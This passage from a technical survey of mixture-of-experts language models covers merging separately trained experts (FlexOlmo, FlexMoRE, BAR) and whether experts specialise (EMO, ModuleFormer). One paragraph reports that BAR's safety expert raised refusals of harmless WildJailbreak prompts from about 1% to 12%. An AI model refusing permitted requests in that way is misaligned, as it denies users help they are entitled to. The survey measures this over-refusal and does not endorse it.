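The frozen parts keep the experts compatible. Each new expert trains on vectors from the same attention layers that will feed it in the merged model, so merging requires no averaging. It also learns to produce outputs that work when added to the public expert's. Since every private expert trains with the same public expert, the private experts' outputs should also work together to some extent, even though those experts were never trained together.

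With $n$ private experts, the router is

$$r(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}$$

Each owner initializes their row to the average embedding of 1,000 private documents, which points it roughly towards the right kind of text, and then trains it. The public row $r_{\text{pub}}$ stays frozen so that all owners measure their scores against the same reference. The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues calls this routing "nonparametric", which is misleading because the rows are trained parameters. The full paper calls it "domain-informed".

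### Why the experts need a negative bias

During private training, the router's mathematics row competes only with the public row. Suppose the public row gives every token a score of 2, while the mathematics row gives mathematics tokens 4 and news tokens 3. The merged model would then rank the mathematics expert above the public one on news articles. The mathematics owner couldn't detect this problem from their own data, because it contains no news.

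Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number $b_i$ to each private expert's score, so that it beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

With a bias of −1.5, the mathematics expert's score on mathematics becomes 2.5, which is still higher than the public expert's 2. On news it becomes 1.5, so the router chooses the public expert. The bias makes the router choose a private expert only when it suits the text clearly better than the public expert does.

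If all the private experts have the same bias, it can't change their order directly, but it can help indirectly by making each row more selective during training. *DistMoE* (2026), a later paper on training with private data, identifies a related weakness. This procedure never trains the public row on public text, so the row doesn't separate public from private text well enough, and scores from different owners aren't really comparable.

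FlexOlmo has an optional final step that partly deals with this. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer then tunes all the router rows together on those documents and other public text.

Shi and colleagues measured how much each part matters in a version with four experts: public text, mathematics, code and educational text.

| Version | Mathematics | Average of eight test groups |
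|---|---|---|
| With final router tuning | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| Without final router tuning | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| Also without bias | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Also without starting rows from document embeddings | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| Without training beside the anchor | 19.3 | 38.8 |

Training beside the anchor is by far the most important part. The bias adds about a point.

Other methods produce comparable scores without gradient training. In Fanì and Ersoy's method, a developer adds a domain by running its text through the model, adding the resulting terms to stored sums and solving for all the router rows again, much as in linear regression. This compares every domain with every other, which FlexOlmo's private training can't do, but the method still averages the attention layers.

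### How well FlexOlmo works

The full experiment used a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. The seven private domains, which stood in for closed data, were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Each domain's expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token, with four of its eight experts active. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks.

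| Test | Public model | Matching expert alone | BTM, top-2 | FlexOlmo, no router tuning | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| Average of all test groups | 42.4 | | 47.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

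Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables give 24% with eight experts and 30% with four, where the score rose from 36.9 to 47.8. About half of the eight-expert gain comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do. The other headline figure, a 10.1% improvement over BTM, the best earlier merging method, matches the tables.

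The merged model beat the matching experts on news writing and scientific papers. It retained 92% of the poetry expert's score, 91% of the mathematics expert's and 82% of the code expert's. Tuning the router raised the average score by a point but lowered the mathematics and code scores, so a developer who cares most about those two might skip it.

The fairest way to judge separate training is to compare it with a mixture trained jointly on all the data. In the four-expert version, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A joint mixture with the same training compute was trained on only half as much data and averaged 46.3, while one with the same amount of data and twice the compute averaged 51.5. Keeping the data apart therefore did not lower the average score at equal compute, but owners who could pool their data and pay for the extra training would get a clearly better model, especially at code, where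 the larger joint run scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo scored 17.3.

Shi and colleagues also applied the method to a stronger model, OLMo-2 7B, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. With added experts for mathematics and code, FlexOlmo averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the released OLMo-2, which was trained with the same amount of compute. But this version of FlexOlmo runs all three of its experts, which takes three times the computation per token, so the comparison favours it.

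### Going from four experts to eight, and leaving one out

The researchers made the eight-expert model by adding four experts to the four-expert one, so comparing the two is a useful test of adding experts later. On the eight groups of tests used for both models, the average score without router tuning fell from 46.8 with four experts to 46.4 with eight. With tuning, it fell from 47.8 to 47.4. The larger model was tested on more questions per task, but this matters little, since the public model's average differed by only 0.1 between the two sets of questions.

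Doubling the number of experts did little harm on average, even without joint training. The exception was a group of five question-answering tasks, where scores fell from 58.6 to 53.2 without router tuning but were 59.8 with it. The old experts were the same in both cases, which suggests that the router caused the drop. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found in MoE-LPR that a short review of the router recovered most of the lost ability.

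Removing an expert is simpler. The developer deletes its feedforward layers and its router row, and the remaining experts take over its share of tokens. Removing the news expert harmed little besides news writing. Removal deletes nearly all of the owner's influence, but the optional router tuning can leave a small amount behind, because a classifier trained on the owner's documents chose some of the text used to tune the other experts' rows. To remove that influence too, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without that text.

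### FlexMoRE: how large an expert needs to be

Every FlexOlmo expert adds 4.3 billion parameters, even when its domain needs fewer. This became a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that wants hospitals, universities and companies to contribute experts and run the combined model on their own machines. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post by Ai2, the research institute behind FlexOlmo, describes how researchers working with the project built a smaller version independently of Ai2.

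Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, store only the difference between each expert and the public model, in compressed form. For each weight matrix,

$$W_i \approx W_{\text{pub}} + BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank, and it determines how much detail the compressed expert keeps. A full matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million entries. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together have 64 × (4,000 + 11,000) = 960,000, about 2% as many. The researchers needed no new training, because they computed the best approximation at each rank from six published FlexOlmo experts.

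The best mixture has 10.75 billion parameters and averaged 47.2 on six groups of tests, compared with 45.5 for the full-size version, which has 33.27 billion. Its experts vary in rank: 2,048 for mathematics, 128 for creative writing and Reddit, 64 for code, 8 for academic papers and 1 for news.

Reasoning needed the largest experts. On BBH, a set of difficult multi-step problems, the experts typically did best at ranks of roughly 2,000 to 4,000, close to full size. On MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, the best rank was typically 4. Only the mathematics expert got worse overall when compressed, even at rank 2,048, where it keeps 69% of its original parameters. Its BBH score fell from 45.9 to 42.9.

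These results are weaker evidence about specialised skills than they seem, because all six groups are general tests. They don't include code generation, news writing or poetry, where FlexOlmo's experts made some of the largest differences. A news expert at rank 1 is almost the same as the public model, so compressing it might improve general scores only by undoing the harm from training on news. The experiments don't show whether the compressed expert can still write news better than the public model.

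The full-size baseline was also weak. It averaged 45.5, while Shi and colleagues' figures for their eight-expert FlexOlmo average 52.2 on the same groups of tests. The published set of experts lacks the educational text expert, and the two evaluations may differ in other ways. The researchers also chose each expert's rank using one of the six groups of tests, which gives the compressed version a slight advantage.

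Pirchert and colleagues found the largest gap when all seven experts were active. The full-size model fell to 41.3, while the best compressed mixture scored 47.1, which is 14% higher. But five of that mixture's six scores match its scores with four active experts to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Another compressed mixture without this problem averaged 45.7, still above the full-size model. Small experts therefore seem to lower performance less than large ones when the router includes them unnecessarily, probably because their outputs stay closer to the public model's.

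## Adding and replacing experts in an instruction-tuned model

BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) adds experts to a model that has already learned to hold a conversation and follow instructions, whereas BTX, Nexus and FlexOlmo merge experts before that stage. Morrison and colleagues started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat assistant based on OLMo 2 and added four experts. These cover mathematics, code, tool use (calling other programs in a fixed format) and safety (refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones).

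The assistant's earlier training had included some older mathematics and code text, but it scored only 23.6 on mathematics and 11.8 on code. The researchers trained the experts on newer datasets to simulate a developer updating a released model as better data appears.

### Three stages of training

As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen anchor expert, here a copy of the chat assistant's feedforward layers. The new expert starts from the feedforward layers of the same model before instruction tuning, so it doesn't inherit the assistant's behavior. Training has up to three stages, with more of the shared layers trainable at each stage.

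| Stage | Experts that go through it | Shared layers that train |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes over the data | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

Mid-training is further pretraining on text from one domain, with a learning rate that falls over time. Supervised fine-tuning here means instruction tuning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a program checks whether each one is right. In a simple version, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a signal of 0.75, which makes it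 more likely, and each wrong answer gets a signal of −0.25, which makes it less likely.

For fine-tuning, the researchers mixed each domain's data with the general data they used for the original assistant. The table shows how much adding the general data affected the results.

| Expert after fine-tuning | Own domain, domain data only | Own domain, mixed data | Chat, domain data only | Chat, mixed data |
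|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 |

Without general data, chat scores collapsed even though every model still contained the frozen anchor. Mixing in general data prevented most of this. It lowered the safety expert's score on its own domain by 2.3 points and raised the mathematics expert's by 8.3. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models combined by averaging their weights. Experts trained on a single objective were hard to combine, while those trained on mixtures stayed strong on both tasks over a wide range of averaging coefficients.

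### Why freezing the shared layers fails

Shi and colleagues could freeze FlexOlmo's shared layers because their experts mainly had to learn to predict new kinds of text. Tool use also adds new tokens, such as those that mark a function call. A new token's embedding has no learned meaning at first, and the output layer has not learned when to produce the token. If both stay frozen, the expert's feedforward layers have to handle a token that the model cannot interpret or reliably produce.

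The tool-use expert scored 20.3 when the embeddings and output layer were frozen and 46.4 when they were trainable. The lower score indicates almost no tool-use ability, since a badly broken model in the same study scored 19.7 on this test and close to zero on mathematics and code.

Freezing the shared layers also kept the mathematics expert's reward flat during reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues suggest that feedforward layers can store new knowledge, but that new behaviour also requires changes in attention. Their tests show that the shared layers need to be trained, but don't confirm this explanation.

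Because the experts train separately, they end up with different versions of the shared layers, which BAR averages. Only the mathematics and code experts change the attention layers, because the other two skip reinforcement learning. Suppose an attention weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 1.08 in the mathematics expert and 1.04 in the code expert. The average over all four experts is (1.08 + 1.04 + 1.00 + 1.00)/4 = 1.03. Averaging therefore reduces each expert's change to a quarter of its original size, and the mathematics expert's feedforward layers run with attention layers that differ from those they trained with.

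After merging the experts, the researchers train only the router, making two passes over 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain. This takes little computation, but whoever merges the experts needs some data from each domain, a requirement that FlexOlmo avoids.

### How much each expert keeps

The table compares each expert, tested with only the anchor beside it, with the finished model of five experts.

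| Domain | Expert alone | Combined model | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8 | 56.2 | 101% |
| Code | 50.4 | 49.9 | 99% |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 | 98% |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 | 99% |

FlexOlmo kept 91% of its mathematics expert's score and 82% of its code expert's. In this test, BAR runs all five experts on every token, which makes its task easier in one respect because the router never leaves out the right expert.

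The mathematics average hides a loss on difficult problems. It combines two tests, GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH. The score rose from 74.8 to 80.8 on GSM8K but fell from 36.8 to 31.6 on MATH. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives MATH scores of 40.0 for what seems to be the same expert and 33.4 for the finished model. Differences of two or three points on a single test may therefore mean little.

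The mathematics expert seems to lose part of what it learned through reinforcement learning when it is merged into the combined model. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 21.1 on MATH alone and 21.3 in the combined model, so merging did not lower its score. Afterward, it scored 40.0 alone but 33.4 in the combined model, a loss of about a third of the improvement. Averaging the attention layers would explain this, since the expert's attention layers change only during reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by restoring the expert's own attention layers for mathematics questions.

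### Adding the experts one at a time

The researchers also built the model step by step and tested it after each addition.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 31.3 |
| + mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 38.9 |
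| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 | 28.4 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 46.5 |
| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 49.1 |

Code and tool-use scores each rose sharply when their own expert was added and then held steady. The mathematics average fell by 1.7 points after the first step, which is within the uncertainty. Safety scores began to rise well before the safety expert was added, probably because of the general fine-tuning data. The mathematics expert scored 72.7 on safety when its fine-tuning included that data and 43.2 when it didn't.

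Each addition leaves the old feedforward experts unchanged but alters the averaged layers and requires retraining the router. The MATH score fell at every step, from 40.0 to 37.3, 32.4 and 31.6. This fits the averaging explanation, because the mathematics expert's changes to attention have full weight at first, then a half, a third and a quarter. If averaging is the cause, further additions would keep weakening those changes, though by less each time.

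The safety expert also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When the researchers added it, the score on a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8 to 88.0, so the failure rate rose from about 1% to 12%. The safety average rose anyway, because the other four tests in it mainly reward refusals. The expert had the same fault on its own, scoring 88.4. A dense model retrained on all the domains, without mid-training, scored 98.8 on the harmless prompts but resisted harmful ones less well on some of the other tests.

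### The drop in chat scores

BAR roughly preserved performance in the domains added earlier and in general knowledge and reasoning, but the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, the model fell from 77.8 to 66.0. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, it fell from 20.0 to 11.4. The abstract's claim that BAR updates experts with "no degradation to existing domains" is therefore not true of chat.

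The new experts probably cause only about half of this drop. A dense model retrained on all the domains scored 43.9 on chat without mid-training and 43.2 with it. It therefore lost 5 to 6 points without any separate experts, presumably because of the new data or how the researchers trained on it. BAR loses another 4.5 to 5 points.

This damage was present before merging. When paired with only the anchor, the finished experts scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat. In the combined model, almost the entire drop came when the mathematics and code experts were added, and adding the other two made no net difference. So there is no sign that each new expert lowers the chat score by another five points, though four additions are too few to be sure.

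One likely cause is that the original assistant had been trained with reinforcement learning to follow precise instructions, the skill that IFEval measures. The new experts started from the model before instruction tuning, and their general data contained only fine-tuning examples. The anchor's layers still retain the effects of reinforcement learning, but they supply only part of each output and now work with altered shared layers.

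Training the router differently might recover some of the lost performance. In MoE-LPR, Zhou and colleagues added a loss term that trains the router to send text in languages the original model already handled to the original expert. BAR's router has no equivalent term for ordinary conversation. Morrison and colleagues do not report how much weight the router gives the anchor on chat prompts, so it is hard to tell how much a better router would help.

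### Replacing one expert

BAR's strongest results come from replacing an expert. In one test, the researchers replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data with reinforcement learning. In another, they replaced a mathematics expert whose training had stopped after fine-tuning with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both times, they left the other experts' feedforward layers unchanged. The table shows the change in each score.

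| Replacement | Knowledge | Reasoning | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code expert | −0.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 | −0.4 | +16.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| New mathematics expert | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +13.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Replacing the code expert changed scores in the other domains by no more than half a point, except in chat. The chat gain is probably a real effect of the new expert, which scored 2.2 points higher on chat than the old one when the researchers tested them separately.

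Replacing the code expert raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points, less than the 20.7-point difference between the new and old experts on their own. The main reason is that the old expert scored 29.7 alone, but the combined model that included it scored 33.4. The mathematics expert, which can also write some code, may have helped.

Adding or replacing individual experts saves compute when updates are frequent. Suppose training on one domain takes one unit of compute. Adding four domains one after another takes 4 units with BAR, whereas retraining on everything each time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. With ten domains, the totals are 10 and 55. This calculation leaves out the router and the extra compute needed to train each expert beside an anchor. A developer can also wait and retrain once for several domains, which removes most of the difference.

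### Comparison with retraining and other ways of merging

| Method | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
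| Further training of the assistant, one domain after another | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Averaging dense experts without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Averaging dense experts after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the first row, because BAR's mathematics and code experts also had mid-training. Full retraining scored 1.4 points higher overall and nearly 10 points higher on code. It also produces a dense model that needs much less computation to run. But it requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the mid-training data, which a developer who builds on someone else's model may not have.

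Morrison and colleagues argue that BAR protects safety because ordinary training runs reinforcement learning for mathematics and code after safety fine-tuning, which weakens the effect of that fine-tuning. The evidence is weak. BAR's lead in safety is only 1 to 4 points, and reinforcement learning raised the mathematics expert's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 but lowered the code expert's from 77.3 to 75.3. Measuring the retrained model's safety before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test.

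BTX's lower overall score comes entirely from code. Without code, BTX scores slightly higher on average, with clearly better results in mathematics and worse results in general knowledge. The researchers think its experts combine less well because they train as independent dense models with no shared anchor. Their version of BTX also trained only the router after merging, while Sukhbaatar and colleagues originally trained the whole merged model on data from every domain. That additional training might have recovered some of the lost code performance.

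Averaging the weights of dense experts that had been through mid-training produced an almost useless model, probably because up to 50 billion tokens of separate training had moved their weights too far apart. Experts that differ less can merge well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* with five experts trained only by reinforcement learning. They summed the experts' changes to the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model, multiplied the sum by 0.6 and added it to the original weights. The merged model averaged 63.7 on eight tests, compared with 63.9 when each test was run on the expert for its domain.

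That average also includes a loss on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the expert scored 49.0 and the merged model 41.0. The changes for mathematics, science and code pointed in similar directions and reinforced each other, while those for instruction following were nearly unrelated to the rest. BAR therefore seems most useful for experts that need a lot of new knowledge. If reinforcement learning alone is enough, simple merging gives a smaller model with most of the benefit.

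### How many experts have to run

Running all five experts takes a lot of computation. If each has 4.3 billion parameters, as in FlexOlmo, the finished model has about 25 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, compared with 7 billion in the original. Each further domain adds another 4.3 billion. FlexMoRE's compression might reduce this, but it worked worst on mathematics.

The researchers also trained and tested routers that use fewer experts.

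| Active experts | BAR overall | BAR mathematics | BAR code | BTX overall | BTX mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 39.7 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 46.7 | 62.1 |

With four of its five experts active, BAR loses less than a point overall. The router can then leave out only one expert, and it rarely seems to leave out one that matters. With two active, BAR's mathematics score is 23.4, almost the same as the original assistant's 23.6. The model still contains the mathematics expert, so the router apparently doesn't select it often enough, or in enough blocks, for it to help. C-BTM, by contrast, did about as well with four of its 128 experts as with all of them.

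In BAR, three active experts did worse than two, which is hard to explain if the router ranks experts by usefulness. BTX's mathematics score also jumps when the number of active experts goes from three to four, so the cause is probably how the researchers trained the routers rather than anything specific to BAR's experts. The researchers suggest splitting each expert into smaller pieces to give the router more choice, but they have not tested this.

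### Related methods from later in 2026

The later studies mostly test other methods of adding abilities rather than BAR itself. Ai2's *BAR* model card lists nine released models, including the original assistant and the separate experts, so other researchers can check the merging step without repeating the training.

Better router training may solve part of the problem with sparse use. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, add a legal and a biomedical expert to models with 8 billion parameters and keep the original feedforward layer as a general expert. Before training the experts, they train the router on 256 examples from each domain and from general text, with the loss

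$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log p_0(x) & \text{for general text} \\ -\log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{irr}}(x)\bigr) & \text{for specialised text} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the weight of the general expert and $p_{\text{irr}}$ is the total weight of the experts for other domains. If the weights for a legal token are 0.5 for the legal expert, 0.3 for the general one and 0.2 for the biomedical one, the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. The loss penalises only the biomedical weight, so the general expert can still contribute to legal text.

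After the experts had trained, the router chose correctly for 90% to 98% of specialised text, compared with 43% to 70% without this preparation. With Llama 3.1, the average legal score rose from 60.3 to 69.0 and the biomedical score from 66.2 to 68.4. Cao and colleagues report that general performance held up, but their tests were mostly multiple choice and they started from pretrained models, so it is still unclear whether this would protect a chat assistant's conversation skills.

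*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) also finds that routing deserves more attention than retraining the experts. Its method freezes small LoRA experts for reasoning tasks and trains a router on 1,000 examples per dataset. Selecting experts outright worked better than blending their outputs, especially in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

Other developers use separate experts as teachers and keep only one dense model. In *Q&A 3*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert describes this as the emerging practice in industry. The student model writes an answer, the teacher for that domain gives probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a student with five teachers averaged 63.3 and scored 47.3 on IFBench, much closer to the expert's score than simple merging got. The distillation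 took less than a fifth of the compute used to train the teachers. Running the student takes no more compute than running the original model, but adding a domain means training the student again with every teacher.

A third option is to put the experts in the model's input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, replace each expert with a "soft prompt", a sequence of 256 learned vectors placed before the user's question. They train each prompt to make a frozen model imitate one expert's correct answers, then combine experts by placing their prompts one after another. This method needs no router, and leaving out a prompt removes its expert.

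They added four prompts to a 4-billion-parameter model, in the order instruction following, science, code and mathematics. The average score over the four domains rose from 50.4 to 61.0 with the first prompt, then to 61.7, 63.7 and 67.8. The final average was slightly higher than the separate experts' 66.6. The prompts still affected one another. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6, and adding the mathematics prompt raised it to 68.4. On six tests outside the four domains, the average rose from 50.3 to 56.6, and no score fell by more than 0.4 points.

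These results avoid BAR's two main weaknesses, the loss of general ability and the resources needed to run large experts. But the teachers differed from the frozen model only by reinforcement learning, which may mostly change how a model uses its existing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not try to compress an expert first trained on billions of tokens of new text, and 256 vectors might be too few to store what it learned.

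Neither method makes it easy to move to a better base model. With BAR, the developer has to retrain every expert and repeat the mid-training for mathematics and code. Soft prompts also have to be retrained, and the developer needs new teachers if the old ones are weaker than the new base model.

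## Do experts specialise when they are trained together?

If nobody assigns domains to the experts in a jointly trained mixture, they may specialise by subject, by grammar or in some way that has no simple description.

### Which experts a text uses and which it needs

Researchers look for specialisation in such a model by recording which experts the router picks for each kind of text, or by removing experts (an ablation) and measuring which abilities get worse. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a router sends 60% of medical tokens to expert A and 5% to expert B. If expert C can do the same work as A, removing A does little harm, because the router will use C instead. Removing B could do much more harm if it is the only expert that has learned drug names.

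Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested how well such usage statistics predict the effect of removing an expert in three open models with 60 to 64 routed experts per layer. At each of 200 positions in Wikipedia text, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the router uses them. They then compared the rise in loss from removing the top-ranked expert for that token with the rise from removing the bottom-ranked one. They tried four statistics at five layers of each model, and none of the 60 combinations reliably predicted which removal would raise the loss more.

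The likely reason is redundancy. OLMoE, one of the three models, uses eight experts per token. Removing seven of them in any one of the early or middle layers tested raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which is an increase in perplexity of less than about 9%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, or perplexity by about 54%. These tests changed only one layer at one token and used general text, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a developer deletes an expert from the whole model.

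### What routers respond to

A router usually multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get a score for each expert, so tokens with similar vectors get similar sets of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) confirmed this in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They argue that any specialisation comes from how the model arranges its vectors, which researchers do not understand well even in dense models. Tokens with very different vectors may also get the same experts. Context affects the choice of experts more in later layers. In the first layer of one model, the word "apple" was sent to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

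Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, then tested the descriptions on new text. They concluded that experts handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert is active mainly in technical documents, so routing statistics can make it look like a science expert even if it stores little scientific knowledge.

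Some experts are heavily used whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU into nine subject areas and examined routing in three models. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 71% of the routing weight across subjects. But the main analysis used the router's scores at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, which would make routing look more alike across subjects than it is.

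They also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the examples they give, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. They did not compare this with suppressing other experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

### ModuleFormer: different experts for different domains

Shen and colleagues trained ModuleFormer with a loss meant to tie experts more closely to their inputs. To see whether this worked, they counted how often the smallest model used each feedforward expert on different parts of the Pile, and compared the domains using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

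$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are expert $i$'s shares of use in two domains. If both domains use the experts in the same proportions, the divergence is 0. With two experts, if one domain splits its use 80/20 and the other splits it 20/80, the divergence is 0.83.

Divergence was lower between similar domains. It was generally higher in ModuleFormer than in a mixture of experts trained with the balancing loss from ST-MoE, so ModuleFormer's routing depends more on the domain. This does not show that a domain needs the experts it uses most.

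The pruning experiment comes closer to testing that. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15 billion tokens of Python code and added a load-concentration loss, which is the entropy $H(m)$ of expert use over the whole batch. Pretraining rewarded high entropy to keep all the experts in use, but fine-tuning penalised it. The loss is 1.39 if four experts share the work equally and 0.69 if only two do, so minimising it pushes the router to use fewer experts for the task. The researchers gave this loss a small weight, 0.001, so that predicting the code remained the main objective.

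After fine-tuning, about half the experts were used less than 0.3% as often as the most-used ones. The researchers divided each expert's frequency of use by the highest in its layer and deleted every expert below a chosen threshold. They could remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Deleting whole layers instead visibly lowered the score. Without the concentration loss, the model did better than with it when more than 75% of the parameters remained, but worse when 30% to 75% remained.

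This result shows that fine-tuning can concentrate a skill in about half of the model, which is useful for a developer who wants a small Python model. It is weaker evidence that a Python module formed during pretraining, because fine-tuning changed both the experts and the router. HumanEval is also an imprecise test for a model this weak, which solved only about 3% of the problems (roughly five) at the first attempt before fine-tuning.

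Shen and colleagues did not prune a standard mixture in the same way. Wang and colleagues, who developed EMO, say they tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found that it was no better than standard mixtures and performed much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

EMO uses the boundaries between documents as a substitute for domain labels. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so Wang and colleagues make them all choose from the same limited pool of experts. For a document with $T$ tokens, the pool is

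$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the list of router probabilities for token $t$ and $d$ is the size of the pool. The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest and picks the top $k$ for each token as usual.

Suppose there are four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token. A document has three tokens:

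| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insulin" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "lowers" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 2. In a standard mixture, "the" would go to expert 3, which might become a specialist in articles. In EMO it has to go to expert 2, so that expert learns to handle "the" in medical documents. Over many documents, groups of experts that often share a pool learn everything their subjects need, including grammar.

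The usual way of balancing the experts works against specialisation. Developers often compute the balancing penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues compute it over a much larger batch spread across many GPUs, so one document can use a few experts heavily if other documents use the rest. This made training much more stable.

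Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a related reason why balancing over small batches may prevent specialisation. They show, for a simplified model, that the balancing penalty trains the router to ignore whatever the vectors in a batch have in common. That could include the documents' subject when a batch contains only a few of them.

The pool size also matters. A trial version of EMO trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6 on MMLU when it could use only 32 experts and 33.6 when it could use all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore draw a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all 128. This raised the scores to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

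### How well parts of EMO work alone

Wang and colleagues compared their main EMO model with a standard mixture of the same design. Both have 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which is always active. They trained both models on the same 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate.

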